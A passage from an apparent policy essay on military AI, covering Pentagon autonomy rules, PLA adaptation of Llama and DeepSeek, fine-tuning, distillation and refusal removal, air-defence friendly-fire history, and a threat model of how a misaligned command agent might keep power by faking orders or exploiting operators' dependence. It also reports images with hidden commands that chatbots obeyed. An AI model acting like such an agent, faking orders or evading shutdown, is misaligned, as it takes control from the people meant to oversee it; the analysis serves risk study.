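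A separate pending Senate bill, S. 4697, defines the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy as the 2022 document as it stood on 1 January 2025. If a law used that definition, the Pentagon couldn't weaken the law's requirement by rewriting the strategy. The same approach would work for Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can otherwise revise whenever it likes.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had got no further than committee. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the Senate bill by its number, S. 4784. By early December there was no sign of a final compromise between the two chambers, so the Senate's AI provisions were still proposals.

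### Built to adapt, or built around the wrong thing

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that his team wrote the text to adapt to new technologies. He was not very worried about an update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His view is reasonable because the definitions depend on what a weapon does, so a language model that selects targets falls under the same rules as any other program that selects them. The Pentagon does not have to amend the directive for each new kind of AI. A rule written around the models of 2023 would probably seem outdated already.

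CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and changing the Pentagon's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. A Just Security article takes a milder position. It argues that autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons, and that the directive gives no clear place to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions. It recommends clearer definitions but says the directive doesn't need a complete rewrite.

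CSIS has identified a gap in the directive. The directive would require senior officials to approve one drone that picks its own targets in a valley. It would not require their approval for a program that ranks every target in a country for officers who have seconds to decide on each, even though the program could affect far more strikes.

However, even under an expanded definition, the weapon system would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, if officers still formally chose the targets. The expansion might also make every update to a map, database or chat tool a change to a weapon, and officials who had to review hundreds of trivial changes would soon stop reading them carefully.

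A better fix would keep the definition of a weapon unchanged and impose duties on developers of software that recommends or ranks targets. They could be required to test the software for omissions, keep complete records of its recommendations and repeat the tests whenever the model is replaced. The update that NSPM-11 ordered could add those duties without action by Congress.

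## The Chinese military's use of Llama and DeepSeek

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US military, and a supplier's contract binds only its customers, so neither applies when a foreign army downloads a model from the internet. Several companies allow this by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can copy, change and run. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is probably the best-documented military user of such models. The earliest documented case is ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that researchers built on Meta's Llama.

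### ChatBIT

Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as news reports and websites. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, judged that existing language models made up too many facts for this work. Two of the six researchers came from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team further trained LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online.

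They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot adapted from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They are poor tests of accuracy because an answer that gives the wrong range for a missile can differ from the right one by a single number.

Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, reported for Reuters that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. But the 90% is a claim about Vicuna, as Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, makes clear. The paper's own result is that ChatBIT beat one other small model by a little. (Reuters also named the base model as Llama 2, but the release date it gave, February 2023, is that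 of the first Llama.)

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized". Its terms banned military use, but it had few ways to enforce them once a model was public. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice president, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. That comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT started with what Llama had learned from a trillion tokens, and the records were needed only to steer it towards military questions.

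ChatBIT is now dated, as its base model is almost four years old. The paper describing it did not specify whether anyone had put the tool into service. Another Llama experiment from the same period dealt more directly with combat, though only in simulation. Engineers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming an enemy's radar while a second AI program adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. According to Cheung, this raised the simulation's score by 25 to 31%.

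### What the PLA has asked for, shown and used

Chinese researchers no longer need Llama, because Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Most of the evidence that the PLA wants these models comes from its public procurement notices. A Reuters review published in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

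The requests cover all three roles a model can hold. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek in an advisory role, to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another document called for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, which sounds much like the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition. The third role, writing code, appears in a May 2026 request for four families of Chinese models to help develop software and AI agents on a military network with no internet connection, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

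A procurement request shows only that some unit wanted something. An awarded contract is better evidence, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, draws on 2,857 award notices for AI-related work. But those notices cover every kind of AI and stop at the end of 2024, before the PLA's rush towards DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that private firms had won most of the DeepSeek contracts. It counted dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months, on a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Secret projects presumably never appear there.

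The best-known demonstration is the P60, a combat-support vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour and runs on DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's role is unclear. The model could be turning spoken orders into routes while other software drives. Beihang University has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack small drones and light aircraft, but a patent doesn't require a working product. The military parade of September 2025 featured many uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, but no one can tell from a parade what software they run.

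Some of the claims are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same work. The planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, which suggests that the 48-hour figure was not measured.

There is very little evidence that the Chinese military (the PLA) uses Llama or DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, thinks the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, because a Chinese contractor claimed to have supplied a tool for this purpose. Two committees of the US House of Representatives searched purchasing records in 2026 and did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS. The PLA probably uses these models for desk work, but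 there is no public evidence of one directing a weapon in service.

Cheung and Lau cite papers in which PLA authors complain that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave risky tactical advice, including overly aggressive target assignments. American researchers found similar behavior when they put Western models in charge of simulated wars.

The US military is interested in open-weight models too. Days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version trained further on military doctrine. More recently, the US military and defence contractors have shown significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a WIRED article listed alongside CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026).

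### How engineers adapt a downloaded model

Developers of closed models can train them to refuse some requests and can usually monitor their own servers for abuse. The table shows what remains of these two safeguards after each step a military might take.

| Step | Original safety training | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model on military computers | Unchanged | Nothing |
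| Fine-tune it on military examples | May weaken, even by accident | Nothing |
| Store each parameter in fewer bits | Mostly survives, perhaps less reliably | Nothing |
| Train a small model on a larger one's answers | Carries over only if those answers reflect it | Requests to the larger model, if the developer hosts it |
| Train it not to refuse | Refusals largely disappear | Nothing |

The ChatBIT researchers used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrow set of examples. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones that adjust the answers, which takes far less computation than retraining everything. Engineers can also use pairs of better and worse answers to train the model to produce the better kind, and in a military project the military decides which answers are better.

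A developer's safety training works in much the same way, so later training can undo it unintentionally. ChatBIT had little safety training to undo, because it was built on the first Llama, which Meta had released with almost none.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training, which matters more for misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It is unclear whether training a model on targeting would have a similar effect, but an army that fine-tunes a model should test its behaviour on many subjects besides targeting.

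Engineers also compress models to fit the limited hardware a drone can carry. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. This compression loses some precision, and compressed models did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests on the law of war. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA artillery experts consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and V3 more suitable. This is odd because both have 671 billion parameters and would need more than 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits. The experts may have had smaller derivatives in mind.

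Distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large model's answers, is another way to get a small model. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on AI, many of which involved distillation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). In one, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting decisions with its communications cut. In another, a PLA unit had GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks.

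A student model learns only what its examples contain, so training it on code summaries, which contain no refusals, doesn't teach it to refuse. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards, and *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) makes the same point. Cheung also notes that Chinese journals publish such work a year or two after it is done, so the published experiments probably understate what the PLA can do now.

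Deliberately removing a model's refusals is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost for Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also cites an American developer's finding that this model can build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Removing refusals makes misuse easier but doesn't give the model aims of its own.

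### A model with no supplier

Anthropic couldn't read what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov or switch it off, so the difference between a closed model on a classified network and a downloaded one is smaller than it seems. But Anthropic knew whom to warn about a dangerous fault. Meta has no list of the armies running Llama, so it could only publish a warning, and readers would have to know which of their products contained the model. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that users can rename and adapt a downloaded model and build it into other products, which makes it much harder to trace than equipment. The PLA is better placed than most users to find the affected products, since its tenders often specify the model and its contractors may maintain what they build.

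A fault in a popular base model could reach a large number of systems. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Low-rank adaptation does not change the base model's parameters, so a hidden behaviour in them might well survive it.

An enemy can download the same base model and practise fooling it. Cheung describes a Chinese experiment in which researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them. An army could test thousands of such pictures on a copy of the other side's base model before a war.

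Distillation may have spread faults between rivals' models. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and that DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. This is weak evidence of copying, because a model could also learn to say these things from the large amount of text online written by American chatbots. If copying did happen on a large scale, an American and a Chinese model might share some faults.

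A frozen copy on isolated hardware is safer in other ways. It has no live update channel for an attacker to take over. A copy on a drone with no link to other drones can't coordinate with the copies on them. Because the military has the model file, its engineers can run the model through a million simulated missions, record its internal activity, and confirm that nobody has changed it since they approved it.

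However, an army that has the file still can't read the model's aims from it, and the model may still recognise the simulations. The offline network in the May 2026 request was meant to support AI agents. If a network like that carried orders to drone units, an agent on it could reach those units without any outside connection. The protection comes from limiting what the model can reach inside the military, which an army can do with an open or a closed model.

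### Whether one side's adoption forces the other's

The Chinese and American militaries each cite the other as a reason to hurry. Chinese strategists hope that AI will narrow the gap with the United States, according to McFaul and Bresnick. American officials told Reuters that their plan to deploy thousands of autonomous drones was meant to counter China's larger numbers.

It is too strong to say that one military's use of language models "forces" its rival to follow. The PLA sought to put Zhipu's models on an office network in October 2024, and Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership the next month. Neither side could have been responding to what the other's models had done in a war. Since then, the PLA's public record has been mostly requests, prototypes and claims that outsiders can't check, which is weak evidence of an advantage that the Pentagon must match. If V3 really does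 assign targets too aggressively, an opponent that moved as hastily as the PLA would mostly repeat its mistakes.

The argument is better for defence against fast attacks. If one side sends a swarm that doesn't wait for human approval, the other may have to let its interceptors fire without it too. That is a reason to build fast interceptors with narrow rules, but not to let a language model control them or to have officers spend less time checking a list of buildings.

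Fear of falling behind can still drive decisions when the evidence is poor. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep that promise. American officials who share that doubt could use it to argue for loosening their own rules, and Chinese officials could argue the same from NSPM-11's order to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Neither government can inspect the other's command software to check whether the fear is justified.

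## How much standing authority militaries give to machines

Standing authority is permission, given in advance, to act within set limits without asking again. Commanders routinely grant it to soldiers. Since about 1980 they have also granted it to some air-defence weapons, because a missile skimming the sea can reach a ship from the horizon in little more than a minute. These fast interceptors, which follow narrow rules, have given militaries their longest experience of letting machines decide when to fire.

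### Weapons that already fire on their own

Navies mount Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, on ships as a last defence against missiles. On the captain's authority, a sailor in the combat centre switches it to automatic. The gun then searches for objects coming at the ship fast enough to be dangerous, fires at them, tracks its bullets on radar and corrects its aim. It does not try to identify whose object it is shooting at. Its effective range is about a mile, and it can empty its magazine of roughly 1,550 rounds in some 20 seconds, after which sailors have to reload it. The crew can use a control panel to make it hold fire.

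Accidents have happened even under such narrow permission. In 1991 the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) released by the battleship Missouri, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a gunnery officer on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri gave the order to fire while an American A-6 towing a practice target was still within range, and the gun shot down the aircraft. Both airmen survived. Leaving the gun inactive has been far deadlier. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors.

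Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can reach targets more than a hundred miles away, so the Navy sets more detailed rules for when it may fire. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the process. Officers write "doctrine statements", which tell the computer how to treat a contact based on its speed, height, heading and identity, and the captain approves them. In some modes the computer prepares a shot and a person has to authorise it. In the most automated mode, Auto-Special, it fires at anything that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. Crews keep that mode for attacks too fast for people to handle. A physical key, the fire inhibit switch, must also be in the right position before any missile can leave the ship.

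Patriot, the US Army's main system against missiles and aircraft, has a small crew in a truck-mounted control station under a junior officer. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer engages whatever it classifies as a qualifying threat unless the crew intervenes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing this as automated operation with a human override. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Patriot has this mode because an Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to arrive. The slides also compare failing to launch, which might let a missile kill thousands of people, with launching at a friendly aircraft, which would kill fewer than ten.

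None of these systems needs an expiry time, as a drone task in Lattice does. The permission lasts until someone changes the setting.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US forces deployed 40 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq and their allies another 22, according to MIT Technology Review. Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, so it did not respond to the battery's electronic query. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen. A British summary quoted by The Register (2004) describes the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology, and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

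On 2 April a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, a headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only that it should prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready the computer fired. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. Nobody deliberately decided to shoot at that moment, but the automatic setting and the order to ready the launchers together amounted to permission to launch. An AI agent that collects separate permissions from several officers could likewise end up with more authority than any of them meant to give it.

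Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in that war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 batteries, which created so many chances for misidentification that even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The 18% rate shows how far to trust a launch once it has happened, while the number of sorties helps explain why testing might never have revealed the fault.

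The board also criticised the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and, according to SpaceNews, thought the operators should have had a greater part in choosing targets. The crews were poorly prepared for that. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. The general in charge of air defence worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

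In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an Army psychologist with long experience of Patriot, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. He thinks people are poor at watching a machine for hours and stepping in at the right second. That is a problem for any plan that relies on a supervisor with a veto, since the supervisor's skills fade when the machine does the work.

US Central Command said friendly fire brought down three F-15E jets over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, and that all six crew members ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* treats the incident as a warning about AI systems, though it is unclear whether automation played any part.

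### The Vincennes: a person decided

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers, believing the plane was an F-14 fighter diving towards his ship, ordered his crew to fire two missiles at it. All 290 people on board died.

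Aegis was not in automatic mode. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, while crew members reported that it was descending. The Navy's investigators concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread their data.

That conclusion understates the designers' responsibility. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, lists the case among accidents to which flaws in acquisition and software development contributed.

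Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down even though a person, Captain Rogers, had to approve the shot. A rule that let Aegis fire automatically, but only at low, very fast missiles, might have spared the airliner, which was slow and flying at about 12,000 feet. A rule that covered any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship would have allowed the same shot. Limits on what a machine may shoot at can therefore matter more than whether a person must approve each shot.

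### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has begun to consider giving machines looser permission to act across more of the kill chain. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual for how US forces choose and strike targets. It did not publish the text, and Bloomberg revealed the change in June. Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that current procedures assume a human operator initiates each action, whereas the new edition envisages systems in which AI starts some steps under human supervision.

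Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the central phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek reads it as the end of the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, which goes further than the public evidence supports. An "action" could be turning a camera towards a suspicious truck or opening a file on a new target, and a manual that describes possible systems does not authorise any of them to fire. The post also notes that the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output. Still, moving people from starting a process to watching it caused trouble for the Patriot crews.

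A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions", and Admiral Cooper promised in March that humans would decide what to shoot and when. These statements describe present practice and could all be true, but they don't bind anyone in 2028. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

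Some signs point towards looser rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's January AI memo apparently dropped a requirement about operators' judgement over autonomous weapons. The published version of Directive 3000.09 still contains it, so the omission may have had little effect.

### A command for autonomous warfare

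On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is meant to get drones and robots into use quickly by joining procurement to operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also announced new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomy.

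The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a headquarters run by people, and setting it up would not authorise any machine to fire. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission from a memo of 30 November. The mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. The relevant effect for a misaligned model would be indirect. If one organisation buys most of the drones and their software, more of them will probably share components.

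Hegseth's new autonomous command may not be set up on schedule, because a new combatant command needs legislation. Senators had already proposed a similar command, led by a four-star general, in their defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*), but that bill has not become law. The start-up money depends on a separate bill whose passage is in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

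### What Ukraine has shown

Ukraine has fought for years under heavy jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. The best-documented response is to automate the end of the flight. A person picks the target on a screen, and the drone keeps flying toward it if the signal drops. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones against Russian airfields, by its own count. Just Security reports that operators still chose the final targets by hand, although the drones could adjust their route after losing contact and identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras.

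Evidence that drones have chosen targets alone is weaker. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has used a drone called the V2U that can find, select and attack targets without an operator, but it has reasons to emphasise the danger of an enemy's weapon. Wondrasek repeats a report that a Ukrainian swarm attacked without human input near Chasiv Yar in 2024. Ukraine denies fielding such systems, and nobody has confirmed the report.

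Automatic attack is also older than the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, flew around until it detected an enemy radar and then dived into it. It could attack only radars that were transmitting, so the enemy could escape by switching the radar off.

### Five measures of authority

For comparison, five measures describe these systems more precisely than the word "autonomous": how many weapons the machine controls, what targets it may attack, over what area, for how long, and how easily people can withdraw that permission. The table scores three systems. The drone swarm and the command agent are both hypothetical. The swarm searches a valley for missile launchers, while the command agent would plan and order strikes for a whole region from the intelligence it receives.

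| Measure | Ship's Phalanx gun | Drone swarm on one mission | Theatre-wide command agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weapons | Low: one or two guns | Medium: six drones, perhaps later hundreds | High: thousands, from several services |
| Permitted targets | Medium: any fast object closing on the ship | Medium: one type of vehicle | High: anything the campaign plan allows |
| Area | Low: about a mile around the ship | Medium: one valley | High: several countries |
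| Duration | Medium: until the crew turns it off | Low: minutes to a few hours | High: months |
| Difficulty of revoking | Low: a switch on board | Medium: a recall message that jamming can block | High: staff may depend on it to fight |

Adding up the scores would be misleading. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a land mine can't tell friend from foe and is hard to recall. A minefield has a great deal of authority by these measures, since it can contain thousands of weapons that anyone can set off for decades. But minefields have never seized power, because a mine can't choose where to be or what to do next. High scores are worrying only in combination, and only for a system that can make plans.

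No military has announced anything like the command agent in the table. The nearest American plan, Agent Network, is part of the Pentagon's January AI strategy and is meant to develop agents for battle management, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, users of the Pentagon's AI portal had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents within five months of its launch, but most presumably do office work. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects and has not explained their status.

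### Keeping power after people try to take it back

A system would need working weapons to stay in control once its operators started to resist, and weapons need a lot of support to keep working.

Suppose a command agent controls 5,000 reusable drones with half-hour batteries, and its operators order it to stop. Keeping every drone in the air would take 10,000 battery changes an hour. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for more than 800 people, and loading munitions would take more. Drones that destroy themselves on impact need no recharging, but the agent can use each one only once. Uncrewed vessels that can stay at sea for weeks and missile batteries that can sit loaded until someone disables them are harder cases, though they too eventually run out of fuel or missiles.

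The 800 people would only have to believe that their orders came from their own commander, not side with the machine. An agent that normally passes on those orders would be well placed to fake them. If a depot sergeant can reach headquarters by a telephone line that the agent doesn't run, the deception could fail within hours. If every line passes through the same command software, it could last much longer.

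Human attempts to seize power also depend on other people's cooperation. The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in the streets. The coup collapsed in three days, in part because military units would not attack the Russian parliament building. In its work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that this protection disappears if machines can replace the soldiers. That is right in principle, but the machines would have to replace the mechanics, drivers and ammunition handlers as well. Even in *AI 2027*, a well-known pessimistic scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), the AI systems wait until robots can run the economy before they turn on people, rather than relying on control of weapons alone.

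The opposing argument is that a military may come to depend on an agent too much to turn it off. If a staff of thousands has shrunk to a few dozen because an agent does their work, turning it off in the middle of a war could mean losing. Commanders would want to be very sure before they did it, and a misaligned agent could exploit the delay. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that an unrecoverable loss of control would probably come during a war, a disaster or some similar shock. By that account, the agent could stay in place without defeating any army, as long as people kept postponing the decision to remove it.

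The gun and the swarm in the table could do terrible harm but could not hold power, since their ammunition or batteries would run out long before people lost the ability to respond. A theatre-wide agent could hold power only if it also controlled resupply or its operators could not manage without it. It could cause a catastrophe without either. An agent that launched several hundred missiles at a nuclear-armed country in an hour might start a war that continued after its operators had switched it off. That risk depends mostly on how many weapons the agent controls and which targets it is permitted to strike. How easily its operators could revoke its authority would barely matter, because the order would arrive too late.

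### Why machines may get more authority

Speed is the oldest argument for giving machines standing authority, and it applies beyond air defence. Kane and Chaudhry mention a goal of making 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven, which would give each member of a 20-person staff 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, the machine's real authority could grow without any change in the rules. Critics raised this danger at a hearing in Washington on 16 September, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

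A drone that needs a pilot is useless once jamming cuts its link, and a unit that loses most of its drones this way will want ones that can complete a mission on their own. Unlike the pressure to act faster, this pressure comes from front-line soldiers, who see the losses themselves.

Competition between states is another factor. Ross Coffman, a retired general who helped run the Army's modernisation command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to take people out of the decision to fire, with weapons that shoot automatically when they detect movement. He offered no evidence there, and his claim, like those about Chinese language models, is hard for outsiders to check.

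Forecasts on this side have tended to be too early. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step, and that he saw great potential for them within six months. More than two years later, people still chose the targets in Operation Spiderweb. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed in 2024 that robots might make up as much as a third of the US military in 10 to 15 years. His forecast was about the number of robots, all of which could still need human permission to act.

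### Why commanders may hold back

Officers remain responsible for decisions they delegate. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes ordering his Ranger platoon to fire in Afghanistan in 2009, when his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all indicated that the targets were enemy. The platoon hit its own side, wounding two Rangers, and Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. He accepts that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer sources of confusion.

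His own story can support either side of the argument, since a careful human with good information still got it wrong. But personal responsibility does give officers a reason to be slow to delegate. A commander who may face an inquiry over an AI system's choice, and who can't explain how the system made it, has little to gain from giving it broad standing authority.

Militaries also limit the authority they give to machines because the machines are unreliable. In the Army's 2024 evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The software has probably improved since then, but no newer public comparison exists. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model into use can delay its adoption, because troops bypass systems they don't trust. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine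 AI determining what to hit, but only once people are confident that it will direct violence where they intend, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. In the same article, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET, says the public underestimates how cautious the military is with new technology, because commanders want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths.

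Users' distrust protects against misalignment only while the system performs badly or strangely. Patriot crews trusted their equipment because it usually worked, and a misaligned agent that behaved well for two years would earn the same trust. Testers might find misalignment that users had missed, but Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in 2025.

Governments also worry about who controls their armed forces. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) showed that rulers who fear coups tend to centralise command, restrict training and promote officers for loyalty, even when this makes their armies fight worse. Such a ruler might refuse to let any one program command thousands of weapons, since whoever controlled the program could use it against him. He might also decide that software is safer than generals because it doesn't form friendships or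 take bribes. Relying on software seems tempting for a regime that trusts its engineers more than its officers, but if the model were misaligned, it would already be in command of the weapons.

Democracies have less reason to fear their generals, but they can also divide control of their weapons, as cautious dictators do. In the United States, that depends largely on who would command the drones day to day. Each service will set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). If those components run separate command software, an agent in one could not give orders to the others' drones.

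## Nuclear weapons locks and the two-person rule

Running each service's drones on separate command software would limit how many weapons one agent could reach, but it would not settle what is required to fire each one. Nuclear weapons have the strictest firing requirements. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear matters, says that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

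The "always" and "never" halves of the rule conflict, because each extra lock can also jam when a real order comes. The Pentagon can test the "always" half. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a 2020 military instruction that gives a probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. The "never" half is a design limit. In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before it gets its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's life. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, so the limit allows a chance of about 1 in 270,000 that any of them ever detonates this way. No test programme could confirm a limit of one in a billion, so engineers have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, and the result depends on whether the parts fail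 independently.

"Positive control" has two meanings in this field. Missile officers use it to mean the ability to launch when the President orders it (the "always" half), as Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. Below, the term means that nobody can use a weapon until an authorised person acts to permit it.

### Locks against accidents

In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Designers have since added better protection against accidental detonation.

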